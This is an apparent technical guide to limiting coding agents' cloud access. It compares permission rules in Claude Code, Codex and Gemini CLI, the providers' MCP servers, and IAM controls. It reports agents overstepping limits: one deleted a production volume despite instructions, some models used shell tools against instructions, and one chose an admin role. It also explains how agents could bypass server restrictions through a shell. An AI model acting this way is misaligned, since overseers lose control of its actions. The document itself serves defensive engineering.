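The guard is part of the program around the model, such as Claude Code. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Telling an agent never to delete anything is therefore not a guard. The agent at PocketOS had a similar instruction and still deleted the production volume.

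### Rule order in three coding agents

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, a developer who wants her agent to only list storage buckets on AWS might deny `Bash(aws *)`, where `*` stands for any text, and allow `Bash(aws s3 ls)`. Claude Code would block the listing command too, because the deny rule also matches it. She would do better to write only the allow rule. Other `aws` commands would then match no rule, and the agent's permission mode would decide what happens to them.

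In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer before running an `aws` command that no permission rule matches. In auto mode, a classifier, a separate model that judges proposed actions, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Many developers therefore see no prompt for a cloud command that their rules don't cover. An ask rule that matches the command still triggers a prompt in either mode.

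Codex relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the commands it runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox has no network access by default, and Codex asks before running a command that needs it. Since `aws`, `gcloud` and `az` need the network for almost everything, most cloud commands trigger a prompt. Developers can change this with rules, which OpenAI still calls experimental. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when rules conflict, "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow". An allow rule skips the prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

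Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, ranks its rules by number. Google's *Policy engine* gives the formula:

`final priority = tier + (rule's number / 1000)`

A user's rules are in tier 4 and an administrator's are in tier 5. Each rule also has a number from 0 to 999, which is divided by 1,000 and added to the tier to give the rule's priority. A user's rule can therefore reach 4.999 at most, so an administrator's rule always overrides it. Within one tier, an exception can override a general rule if it has a higher number. If the developer blocks `aws` with the number 100 and allows `aws s3 ls` with 200, the priorities are 4.1 and 4.2, and the listing command runs.

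| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When several rules match | deny, then ask, then allow | the strictest rule wins | the highest priority wins |
| Can a narrow allow rule override a broad block? | no | no | yes, with a higher priority |
| Cloud command that matches no rule | a prompt in Manual mode, the classifier in auto mode | a prompt, if the command needs the network | a prompt |

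Fewer people now use Gemini CLI. In *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, Google set 18 June 2026 as the date it would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users. Organisations with certain licences and users with paid API keys keep access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Enola.dev, a third-party wiki, lists the rule order in Antigravity CLI as deny, ask, allow. If that is right, an exception that relied on priority numbers in Gemini CLI won't work there.

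All three guards also have to handle several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line and skips the prompt only if every part qualifies. Codex does the same for simple lines but treats a script with more advanced shell features as a single command. Saving output to a file counts as one of those features, so a rule that allows a command to list machines may no longer match if the command also saves the list. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation when output goes to a file, unless the rule permits writing to files this way.

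### Allowed lists and forbidden lists

A list of allowed commands stops any command that isn't on it, while a list of forbidden commands lets any unlisted command run. This difference matters most when a provider adds commands. If AWS introduces a new way to delete databases, an agent with an allowed list has to wait for approval before using it. An agent with a forbidden list can use it as soon as the developer updates `aws`, and she may not know that it exists. With an allowed list, she may have to answer some needless prompts about other new commands, but she can add the harmless ones to the list.

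Wildcards give an allowlist some of the same weakness. A rule that allows every `aws` command beginning with `get-` for some service also allows any `get-` commands AWS adds to that service later, whatever they return.

Developers can combine the two lists and require approval for everything else. Kiro's *Permissions migration* describes a similar default for AWS's agent, which runs common read-only commands, blocks changes to its own settings and asks about other operations. Claude Code also has a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls` and `grep`, but Anthropic's description of the set doesn't include any cloud CLI. Developers who want identity checks to run without review have to write that rule themselves.

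### Where each cloud puts the verb

A guard can judge a command by its verb, which is less tedious than listing every harmless command by name, because each provider has hundreds of them. In `aws`, the verb usually begins the operation name, as in `describe-instances` or `get-caller-identity`. In `gcloud` and `az`, it usually comes after the type of resource, as in `gcloud compute instances list` and `az vm list`.

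Most rules compare a command from left to right, which suits AWS better. In Claude Code, the single rule `Bash(aws ec2 describe-*)` covers every EC2 `describe` command. In `gcloud`, the verb comes after the resource, so the developer needs a separate rule for each group of resources, such as `Bash(gcloud compute instances list *)`. A wildcard before the verb would cover several groups at once, but it would also match any other text in that position, including other subcommands and options. Anthropic advises against this, and Claude Code warns about such allow rules at startup.

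Codex compares whole words, so the developer has to write `describe-instances` in full even for AWS, but one rule can list several alternatives for the same position. OpenAI (2026) published two such rules from its own company settings. One allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which read proposed code changes on GitHub. The other allows the verbs `get`, `describe` and `logs` in `kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers. Because `kubectl` takes its verb first, this one short rule covers every kind of resource, including Secrets, which hold passwords and keys. The rule therefore lets the agent print those passwords and keys if its principal has permission.

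The position of options matters too. A rule for `aws ec2 describe-instances` won't match if the agent puts `--profile test` straight after `aws`, and the developer gets a needless prompt. If the option comes at the end, the rule matches, but it also matches `--profile production`, because it checks the kind of command and not which account the command will reach.

### A verb rule on eight commands

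A guard might apply a simple rule based on the command's verb. For `aws`, the verb is the part of the operation name before the first hyphen. For `gcloud` and `az`, it is the part before the first hyphen in the last word of the command's name. If the verb is "describe", "get", "list" or "show", the command runs. Otherwise a person has to approve it.

| Command | Verb | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
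| `aws sts get-caller-identity` | get | run | correct |
| `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | terminate | hold | correct |
| `aws s3 ls` | ls | hold | needless stop |
| `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value` | get | run | missed secret |
| `gcloud compute instances list` | list | run | correct |
| `gcloud secrets versions access` | access | hold | correct |
| `az vm delete` | delete | hold | correct |
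| `az storage account keys list` | list | run | missed secret |

The rule handles five of the eight commands correctly, stops one needlessly and allows two that reveal a secret. The commands were hand-picked, so these counts don't estimate how often a verb rule fails in practice. All three errors involve reads. The rule catches both deletions, but it can't distinguish a command that lists machines from one that lists keys.

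All three providers have a command that reads a stored secret. The rule correctly stops Google's, but only because Google happened to use the verb "access". It would let the other two run, including Azure's `az keyvault secret show`.

To apply the rule, a guard has to know where the command name ends. In `gcloud secrets versions access latest`, the name ends at `access`, and `latest` is the version the user wants. A guard that took the last word before the options would mistake `latest` for the verb. The guard therefore needs a copy of each tool's command list, and somebody has to keep that copy up to date.

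The developer can fix the three errors by requiring approval for the two reads that return secrets and allowing `aws s3 ls`. The rule then gets all eight right, but only because she fitted it to them. It would still allow `aws sts get-session-token`, which prints temporary credentials, because that command has the same service and verb as the identity check, `aws sts get-caller-identity`. Allowing the identity check by its full name is safer than allowing everything that begins with `aws sts get-`.

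A rule on command text can't cover every way of making the same API request. Anthropic writes that a Bash rule covers the form of a command Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". If the agent must never delete a certain database, its principal should not have permission to delete it. The guard can then help catch ordinary mistakes among the actions the principal is allowed to take.

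### Hooks that run before the command

A hook is a program that the user registers with the agent to run at a set point in its work. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook runs before each tool call and can block the call, force a prompt or skip the prompt. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents gives the full order of checks as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and finally a function the developer supplies.

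Hooks are suitable for adding stricter checks because they can block a command that an allow rule permits but can't approve one that a deny rule blocks. However, a mod, a kind of add-on that the user installs, can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused, unless the computer has settings managed by an organisation or the user has signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

Unlike a text rule, a hook can look up facts that aren't in the command. Before a deletion, for instance, it could run an identity check with the same profile and environment and block the deletion unless the account number belongs to a test account. That would have helped in Imperva's example, where the developer approved the right command for the wrong account.

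### Using a secret without showing it to the model

The AWS hook that blocks agents from reading secrets is part of `aws-core`, a plugin for coding agents including Claude Code and Codex. The plugin also contains written guidance for the model and a wrapper program called `asm-exec`.

Suppose an agent has to count the customers in a database whose password is in AWS Secrets Manager. If the agent tries to read the password with `get-secret-value`, the hook blocks the call and returns a message telling the agent to use a reference instead. The agent then writes the database command with a reference in place of the password. The reference contains the secret's name and the field to read. The agent passes the command to `asm-exec`, which fetches the password, inserts it and starts the database program as a child process. Only the program's output, the number of customers, returns to the model.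 The transcript contains the secret's name but not the password.

The hook also blocks `batch-get-secret-value`, the equivalent calls in scripts and MCP tools, and direct requests to the local service that supplies secrets. Hooks load when a session starts, so AWS tells users who install the plugin mid-session to restart the agent.

The password can still leak because it is in the wrapper's memory and in the arguments of the child process. If the database program includes the password in an error message, the model receives it.

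The agent could still delete every customer record through the same wrapper without seeing the password. `asm-exec` works only if the principal has permission to read the secret, so an administrator can't reinforce the hook by removing that permission. The administrator can, however, limit the permission to the secrets the agent needs and give the database user that the password belongs to read-only rights.

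With the plugin, the verb rule above would miss one secret instead of two. The hook would catch `aws secretsmanager get-secret-value` but not Azure's `az storage account keys list`, which isn't on AWS's list of blocked calls.

### What people see and what they approve

When a guard holds a command, someone has to judge it from what the prompt shows. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows a short description, the command and up to four choices: approve it once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second choice saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same repository (the project's folder of versioned files), so a quick approval may let a similar command run days later without another prompt.

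An approval prompt can show a command accurately without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Cloud commands have the same problem. A prompt that shows `aws rds delete-db-instance` with a database's name doesn't show whether that database is a spare copy or the only one.

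Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report cited by *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Neither figure by itself shows carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when the decision interests them.

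In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

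The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells the product with the classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their employer's production account. The comparison doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands either, and a guard that blocked everything would score 100%. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real developers could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

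In the survey *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A code review won't reveal a deleted database or a printed password, because neither appears in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough. The sample wasn't representative, and a survey can't show which caused the other.

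According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive when they get many prompts.

Automatic review is the main alternative. Codex has an optional reviewer that checks only the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and it refuses an action if the review itself fails. Unlike a verb rule, such a reviewer can compare a command with the user's request. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the change. A verb rule would probably have held the command for approval, but the person reviewing it would have needed to know what the role's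 name meant.

However, users can't easily see how such a reviewer decides. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, in which users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on opaque automated review. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

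Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People are likely to review these changes better if they see few other prompts.

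## The providers' own command servers for agents compared

A command guard checks what an agent is about to run in the user's shell. An agent can also pass the command to an MCP server, which runs it and returns the output. AWS and Google Cloud each offer two such servers, one that the provider operates and one that users run themselves. Azure customers can use the Azure MCP Server, which now writes `az` commands instead of running them, or azure-api-mcp, an open-source project that runs them.

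These servers differ in how firmly they restrict an agent. The model can't override a block in the server's code, but an instruction in the tool's description not to use a command works only if the model follows it. IAM permissions are stronger than either, because they also apply to requests that don't pass through the server.

### The managed AWS MCP Server

AWS launched this server as a preview at its re:Invent conference in late 2025. AWS (2026) announced on 6 May 2026 that it was generally available and that customers pay only for the resources their agents use. The server started in two regions, and the change log that AWS (2025) has kept for its toolkit since the preview lists six more in the entry for 30 September 2026. An agent can connect in one region and work on resources in another.

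The server has nine tools. According to AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools*, five of them look up documentation, regional availability and skills, which are written procedures for particular tasks. The other four work on the customer's account:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `call_aws` | makes requests to most of AWS's more than 15,000 API operations |
| `run_script` | runs Python code that can make many such requests |
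| `get_presigned_url` | creates a link for uploading or downloading a stored file |
| `get_tasks` | checks on a long-running task |

AWS runs the Python code in a sandbox. It says the sandbox has the user's IAM permissions but no network access, and that the code can't reach the user's files or shell. This protects the user's laptop more than the cloud account. A script that lists idle machines in eight regions replaces eight separate calls, so a person may need to approve it only once. A very similar script could stop all those machines, also with one approval, so the reviewer has to read the code.

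A link from `get_presigned_url` is in effect a short-lived credential for one file, because it works for anyone who has it until it expires. The link enters the model's input like any other tool output.

The same request can give different answers through the server and in the shell. AWS says the server uses `us-east-1` unless the user sets another region in the agent's configuration or names one in the request. Suppose a developer's test machines are in Ireland, and her `aws` profile specifies that region. In the shell, `aws ec2 describe-instances` lists the machines. If neither she nor the agent specifies a region for the server, it queries `us-east-1`, in Virginia, and returns an empty list. An agent that trusted this list might create the machines again.

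An agent can connect to the server in two ways. In the older one, a program called MCP Proxy for AWS runs on the user's computer and signs each request with the local AWS credentials, such as those from `aws login`. If the user has several profiles, the agent can choose one for each call, but only from those the user declared when the proxy started.

Since July 2026, users can instead sign in through the browser with OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. AWS issues an access token that lasts an hour and renews it for up to 12 hours. The token gives the agent no permissions beyond the user's own. AWS ties the token to the server and to the agent's program, and encrypts the IAM credentials inside it so that the program can't read them.

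### AWS permissions that no longer have any effect

AWS used to have separate permissions for this server. It described `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` as permission to use the service and `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` as permission to call its read-only tools. A third, `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`, was for tools that could also make changes, and an administrator could deny it to limit agents to the read-only tools.

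AWS said on its security blog that it was dropping this scheme so that agents could use the permissions their users already had. The server now marks each request as coming through MCP and forwards it to the target service, which applies the principal's ordinary permissions.

AWS says the old permissions no longer have any effect, whether a policy allows or denies them. A leftover rule that allows one is harmless, but a leftover denial can give false confidence. Suppose a company denied `CallReadWriteTool` during the preview to stop agents from changing production. The rule in its policy still looks right to an auditor, but an agent can now delete anything its principal can delete. The company has to replace the rule with one that checks for the MCP mark on a request.

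AWS expects customers who want read-only agents to set that restriction in IAM or in organisation-wide policies. One part of the server, a capability for troubleshooting Lambda functions that AWS added in August 2026, is read-only by design.

The proxy also has a `--read-only` option, which is off by default. AWS documents it for the MCP server of its Kubernetes service, where it disables every tool that may need write permission. This works well on a server with many narrow tools, but on the general AWS server `call_aws` handles both listing and deletion, so disabling it would also stop the agent from reading.

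### The self-run AWS server

The AWS API MCP Server runs on the user's computer. AWS (2025) released it as a developer preview in July 2025. Version 1.5.0 came out in August 2026, but AWS now describes the server as superseded by the managed one. AWS recommends that users who switch remove the old server from the agent's configuration, because the overlapping tools can confuse agents. AWS still lists the managed server as a preview on its page of open-source servers, so readers may find conflicting information about its status.

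The main tool on this server is also called `call_aws`. It accepts only valid `aws` commands, so the agent can't use it to run arbitrary programs. It refuses six operations that would start other programs on the computer, including `aws emr ssh`. By default, it runs almost any other command that the principal's permissions allow. The user can restrict it with four settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
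|---|---|---|
| `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` | off | runs only commands on a list of known read operations |
| `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT` | off | asks the user before any command that isn't a read |
| `denyList` | no commands | blocks the commands the user lists |
| `elicitList` | no commands | asks the user before the commands they list |

The server enforces these settings itself. The two that prompt the user for consent require an agent program that supports elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question.

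The two lists match exact commands and don't accept wildcards. To stop an agent from deleting anything in IAM, the user has to list `aws iam delete-user`, `aws iam delete-role` and every other deletion command separately. A deny list also misses commands that AWS adds later, so `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` is safer for an agent that only needs to read.

Read-only mode doesn't keep secrets from the model. AWS warns that some read operations return credentials or other sensitive information. It classifies `get-secret-value` as a read, so an agent in this mode should still be able to print a password if its principal has permission.

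The setting also doesn't protect the user's computer, only the cloud account. A command that reads from AWS may save what it reads to the computer, and `aws s3 sync` can overwrite a whole folder without warning. By default, the server rejects commands that name a path outside its working folder, but it doesn't check other files that a named file refers to.

AWS advises against connecting the server to untrusted data, such as logs that contain raw text from users. LogJack measured this danger. The advice is hard to follow because an agent often has to read logs to find a fault, and troubleshooting is one of the uses AWS promoted for the server in 2025.

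AWS strongly recommends setting the variable `AWS_API_MCP_PROFILE_NAME` to choose the server's credentials. If it isn't set, the server searches for credentials as boto3 does, so it may use a forgotten key in an environment variable and reach that key's account.

### Google Cloud's remote server

Google Cloud's remote server runs `gcloud` on Google's infrastructure. The agent sends it a command and gets back the output, any error messages and any files the command created. If a command needs an input file, the agent includes the file's contents in the request.

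Google Cloud's Cloud CLI remote MCP server has two tools. `run_gcloud_command` runs `gcloud`, and `run_bq_command` runs `bq`, the command-line tool for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud CLI remote MCP server* labels only `run_bq_command` as a preview.

The description of `run_gcloud_command` in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* warns the model that the tool is "NOT restricted to read-only commands" and gives deleting a virtual machine as an example. Google also labels the tool as destructive. The agent's request contains only a project, a command and any input files, so it has no read-only option.

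A principal needs the `mcp.tools.call` permission to use Google's server, as well as permission for whatever the command does. An administrator can withhold `mcp.tools.call` to keep a principal off the server without affecting that principal's use of `gcloud`. AWS abandoned this kind of separate permission.

The project named in the request determines which project's quota is used and where Google checks that the service is enabled. The command itself acts on the project given in its `--project` option, so an approval prompt could show a test project in the request while the command deletes a machine in production. The server has no saved default project, so a forgotten setting on the developer's laptop can't redirect the command.

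Google's description of the tool encourages the model to correct a command and try again after an error. Google also labels the tool as not idempotent, which means a retry after a timeout could create a second machine. Google tells the model to avoid timeouts by using `--async`, which makes `gcloud` return before a long operation has finished. The agent then has to check whether the operation succeeded.

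The agent signs in through OAuth with a Google Cloud identity. Its token covers all Google Cloud services, so the identity's permissions limit what the agent can access. Google Cloud recommends a separate identity for agents, with only the permissions they need.

### Which of Google's prohibitions the server enforces

Google publishes a list of `gcloud` commands that the remote server doesn't support. The tool's description has another list, of commands that an agent "MUST NOT execute", which only partly matches the first.

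| `gcloud` commands | Unsupported by the server? | Forbidden in the text for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| `auth`, `config`, `init`, `survey` | yes | yes |
| `iam service-accounts` | yes | no |
| `app deploy`, `app instances ssh`, `billing`, `components`, `docker`, `feedback`, `info`, `meta` | not listed | yes |

A model that tries a command in the first two rows should get an error. For commands in the last row, the only documented barrier is the instruction to the model, and LogJack showed that a model may ignore such an instruction. The server may refuse these commands too, since Google calls its list of unsupported commands incomplete and may change it without notice, but a user can't count on that.

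The documented refusals cover some dangerous commands. `gcloud auth` includes the command that prints an access token, and `gcloud iam service-accounts` includes the one that creates a service account key. Neither list includes `gcloud secrets versions access`, which returns stored passwords, or `gcloud projects add-iam-policy-binding`, which gives a principal wider permissions. An agent can use both if its permissions allow it, unless the server has an undocumented block on them.

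Customers can use Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses, to screen traffic between the agent and the server, though it missed every planted text in LogJack. If customers also turn on its logging, Model Armor records each message in full, so a password that a command returns would be in the logs as well as in the agent's transcript.

### The self-run gcloud server

Google also publishes a server that runs `gcloud` on the user's own computer. Its only tool is also called `run_gcloud_command` but follows different rules. Google Cloud's *gcloud MCP Server* describes version 0.5.3, which Google last updated on 5 January 2026. Google calls the server a preview and says it isn't an officially supported product.

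By default, the server blocks commands that can run arbitrary input or start an interactive session. The user can add a deny list or an allow list. The server enforces these restrictions in its own code, so they apply regardless of which commands the model tries to run. An allow list of only harmless listing commands would work as a read-only mode.

The server uses the active `gcloud` account, so it normally has all the permissions of the developer who signed in. Google Cloud suggests having it impersonate a service account with a limited role. The server can then do only what that role permits, even if a command gets past the lists.

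### The Azure MCP Server

Microsoft has changed how this server handles `az`. In its older documentation, Microsoft described a tool that could run any Azure CLI command the agent supplied. In the newer documentation, the agent supplies the user's aim, such as creating a storage account, and the tool generates an `az` command and returns it as text. One sentence on the newer page still refers to commands that the tool "executes", but the tool's inputs and labels fit only generating commands.

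Microsoft labels the new tool read-only, non-destructive and not secret. The labels are correct because the tool only returns text, but that text might be a command that deletes a whole resource group. An agent can presumably get such a command even in the server's read-only mode, then run it in the shell with the user's `az` sign-in.

The server's confirmation prompt for secrets doesn't apply to commands run in the shell either. If the agent has the server generate `az keyvault secret show` and then runs that command in the shell, the request doesn't go through the server, so the server can't prompt for confirmation.

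The new design has an advantage for users with a good command guard. The agent now runs the `az` command in the shell, so the developer's rules for shell commands apply to it. A rule that holds every `az vm delete` for approval would not have matched the same command inside a call to the old tool.

### The azure-api-mcp project

The azure-api-mcp server runs `az` commands. *Azure API MCP* (2026) describes three layers of checks in version 0.0.5, which was published on 12 January 2026 and has since been replaced by a newer version.

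The first layer is always on. A command must begin with `az` and can't refer to a parent folder or contain the characters that a shell uses to combine commands or redirect output. These checks stop an agent from using the tool as a general shell, but they don't restrict what `az` does in the cloud account. They may also reject some harmless commands, because the `--query` option of `az` can use `|` to filter results.

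The second layer is a deny list that the user has to turn on. It blocks commands such as `az login`, `az group delete` and `az ad user delete`, which removes a user from an organisation's directory.

The third layer is a read-only mode, also off by default, which allows only commands that match patterns such as "list", "show" and "get-". If the patterns work as described, they let through reads that return secrets, such as `az storage account keys list` and `az account get-access-token`, just as a simple verb rule in a command guard would. A user can replace the patterns with a stricter set.

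*Azure API MCP* warns that a model may find ways past these checks and recommends using Azure roles to limit what the server's identity can do. With the Reader role, for example, the agent can't change resources, whatever the server's settings. For production, the project recommends running the server on Azure's Kubernetes service with its own identity, so the agent's permissions don't depend on the user's. On a laptop without such an identity, the server uses the developer's existing `az` session.

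### The six servers side by side

| Server | Default mode | Read-only switch | Blocked commands | Treatment of secrets | Credential used | Place of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS MCP Server (managed) | reads and changes | policies in IAM; `--read-only` in the proxy for whole tools | operations it doesn't support | depends on IAM; the `aws-core` hook can block some reads | local AWS credentials through the proxy, or an OAuth token | mainly IAM |
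| AWS API MCP Server (self-run) | reads and changes | `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` | six operations, plus the user's deny list | can return them even in read-only mode | a local AWS profile or other AWS credentials | the server, then IAM |
| Cloud CLI remote MCP server | reads and changes | none in the tool | `auth`, `config`, `iam service-accounts` and others | refuses `gcloud auth`; reads of stored secrets depend on IAM | a Google Cloud identity, through OAuth | Google's server, then IAM; some rules only in text for the model |
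| gcloud MCP server (self-run) | reads and changes | none, but an allow list can replace one | interactive commands and others, plus the user's deny list | depends on the lists and IAM | the active `gcloud` account or an impersonated service account | the server, then IAM |
| Azure MCP Server | generates `az` commands; other tools act on Azure | yes, for its own tools | none for generated commands | asks before its own tools return secrets | the shell's `az` sign-in for generated commands | the server for its own tools; the command guard and Azure roles for generated commands |
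| azure-api-mcp | reads and changes | `--readonly` | shell operators, plus an optional deny list | read-only patterns appear to allow some | its own Azure identity or the existing `az` session | the server, then Azure roles |

None of these servers can control what an agent does through a separate shell. If the self-run AWS server is in read-only mode and blocks an agent from deleting a machine, the agent can still run `aws ec2 terminate-instances` in the shell with the same profile. It may do this only to finish the task. In TheMCPCompany's tests, GPT-4.1 and o3 turned to command-line tools against instructions.

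On AWS, a shell also gives the agent access to profiles that the developer didn't declare to the managed server's proxy, and requests made from the shell don't have the MCP mark. The self-run server keeps its deny list in the user's home folder, so an agent that runs as the same user may be able to edit the list.

Google's remote server rejects `gcloud auth`, but the same command works in the shell if the developer has signed in there, even without the `mcp.tools.call` permission. The self-run Google server can impersonate a service account with few permissions, but the agent can still use the developer's account in the shell. Similarly, if azure-api-mcp has its own limited identity but the developer is still signed in to `az` on the laptop, the agent can use the developer's account there. The Azure MCP Server generates commands that the agent must run in a shell, so the server never controls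 them.

The servers' restrictions are much more useful if the agent's shell has no access to cloud credentials. On AWS, for example, a developer could connect the agent through the browser-based OAuth sign-in and not run `aws login` on that computer. The agent could still edit code and run local tests, but an `aws` command would fail unless it found another credential in a file, an environment variable or the metadata service. This would be less convenient for the developer, because her own `aws` commands and any tests that need AWS would also fail on that computer.

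## Limiting what the credential can do in each cloud

A developer who wants to keep using `aws` on her own computer can give the agent a credential with few permissions. The provider then refuses any request that the agent's principal isn't permitted to make. This holds whether the request comes from a CLI, a Python script or an MCP server, and whether the agent is making a mistake or following a planted instruction. The provider checks the request that a command produces, so nobody has to recognise a dangerous command from its text.

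The agent could still reach her own sign-in on the same computer, so it is safer to run the agent on a virtual machine or in a container that holds only the narrow identity.

### AWS: policies that narrow a role

On AWS, an administrator gives a role permissions by attaching policies that allow actions. Other kinds of policy can limit those permissions. A permissions boundary sets the maximum for one user or role. A session policy sets the maximum for a single session, and the program that assumes the role supplies it when the session starts. Service control policies (SCPs) set the maximum for the principals in an account or group of accounts. Resource control policies (RCPs) set the maximum for access to the resources in those accounts, even when the principal belongs to another company.

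None of these adds a permission. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the result is an intersection. For a resource with no policy of its own, the rule is:

`allowed = role policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ SCPs ∩ RCPs, minus explicit denials`

A layer that the customer hasn't set up imposes no limit. Suppose a role's policies allow listing, restarting and deleting machines, its boundary allows listing and restarting, and the session policy allows only listing. The agent can then only list machines. If a colleague later attaches administrator rights to the role, the agent's session still can't delete a machine.

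Within one account, AWS adds the permissions in a policy attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket or a secret, to those in the role's own policies. If a bucket's policy grants access directly to an IAM user or a particular role session, AWS allows the request even if the boundary or session policy doesn't mention the action. An explicit denial still blocks the request, so a company that never wants an agent to read certain secrets should write one instead of just leaving the permission out.

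Session policies suit a company that writes its own agents, because the company's code can request a narrower credential before each tool call. In an example from AWS, a data-reading tool gets a one-hour session limited by the general read-only policy. A coding agent with shell access is harder to restrict this way. If the shell can reach the credential that started the session, the agent can use it to start another session without the policy.

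### Google Cloud: allow policies, deny policies and constraints

In Google Cloud, an allow policy records which principals have which roles. An administrator can attach it to a single resource, a project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation, and everything below inherits it. Google adds these grants together, so giving a principal a narrow role on one test machine does little to limit it if it is also an Editor on the project, which lets it change most resources there.

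A Google Cloud deny policy takes permissions away from the principals it names, whatever roles they have. An administrator could attach one to the organisation to stop the agents' service account from deleting virtual machines in any project. Deny policies don't support every permission, so the administrator has to check Google's list first. Google Cloud also has principal access boundaries, which limit the resources a principal can reach but not what it may do with them.

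Organisation constraints restrict how anyone, even a project's owner, may configure resources. For example, one prevents anyone from creating service account keys, and another prevents virtual machines from having public IP addresses. These constraints block particular dangerous settings, but the credential still needs a narrow role.

A customer can give an agent fewer permissions than its user has by having `gcloud` impersonate a service account with a narrow role. On a laptop, the agent could skip the impersonation and use the user's own sign-in. Running the agent on a virtual machine with the narrow service account attached avoids this, as long as nobody signs in there with a broader account.

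### Azure: role assignments, deny assignments and locks

An Azure role assignment gives a principal a role at a particular scope, which can be a management group (a set of subscriptions), a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. As in Google Cloud, assignments add up, and each applies to everything within its scope. A role can list exceptions under `NotActions`, but these only subtract from that role, so the principal can still perform an excluded action if another assignment allows it.

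Azure deny assignments override roles, but customers have not normally been able to create them directly. Azure creates them, for example, when a customer sets a deployment stack (a group of resources managed as one unit) to block deletions or all changes. The block applies to everybody except the principals the customer exempts, so it is a clumsy way to restrict only an agent.

Resource locks also apply to everybody. A delete lock lets people read and change a resource but not delete it. A read-only lock blocks changes too. It even stops people from restarting a virtual machine or listing a storage account's keys, because Azure treats both as actions rather than reads. Neither lock protects the data inside a resource, so somebody with the right permissions can still delete every file in a locked storage account. An Owner or a User Access Administrator can remove a lock, but a Contributor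 can't.

| Means of control | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting permissions | policies on a user, role or resource | roles in allow policies | role assignments at a scope |
| Maximum for one principal | permission boundary | principal access boundary, for resources only | no general equivalent |
| Narrower access for one task | session policy | impersonation of a narrow service account | sign-in as a narrower principal |
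| Denial aimed at one principal | explicit denial in a policy | deny policy | not normally available to customers |
| Limits across an organisation | SCPs and RCPs | deny policies and organisation constraints | roles at a management group, and Azure Policy for settings |

These differences matter most when somebody has already granted the agent too much access. On AWS or Google Cloud, an administrator can leave the broad grant in place and deny the dangerous actions to the agent's principal. On Azure, the administrator usually has to find and remove the broad role assignment.

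### What the broad read-only roles can read

All three providers offer a ready-made read-only role, which an administrator in a hurry might well choose for an agent. The roles differ in what they let the agent see.

| Role | List machines? | Read stored files? | Read the secret manager? | Other places a secret may appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS ReadOnlyAccess | yes | yes | no | Parameter Store, files and queues |
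| AWS ViewOnlyAccess | yes | no | no | names and labels |
| Google Cloud Viewer | yes | usually | no | machine metadata and files |
| Azure Reader | yes | no | no | readable settings and logs |

AWS warns that a principal with the ReadOnlyAccess policy can read data in storage buckets and DynamoDB databases. The policy, as published in AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess*, allows every storage operation that begins with `Get`. It also allows listing and describing secrets in Secrets Manager, but leaves out `GetSecretValue`, the permission needed to read a secret's value.

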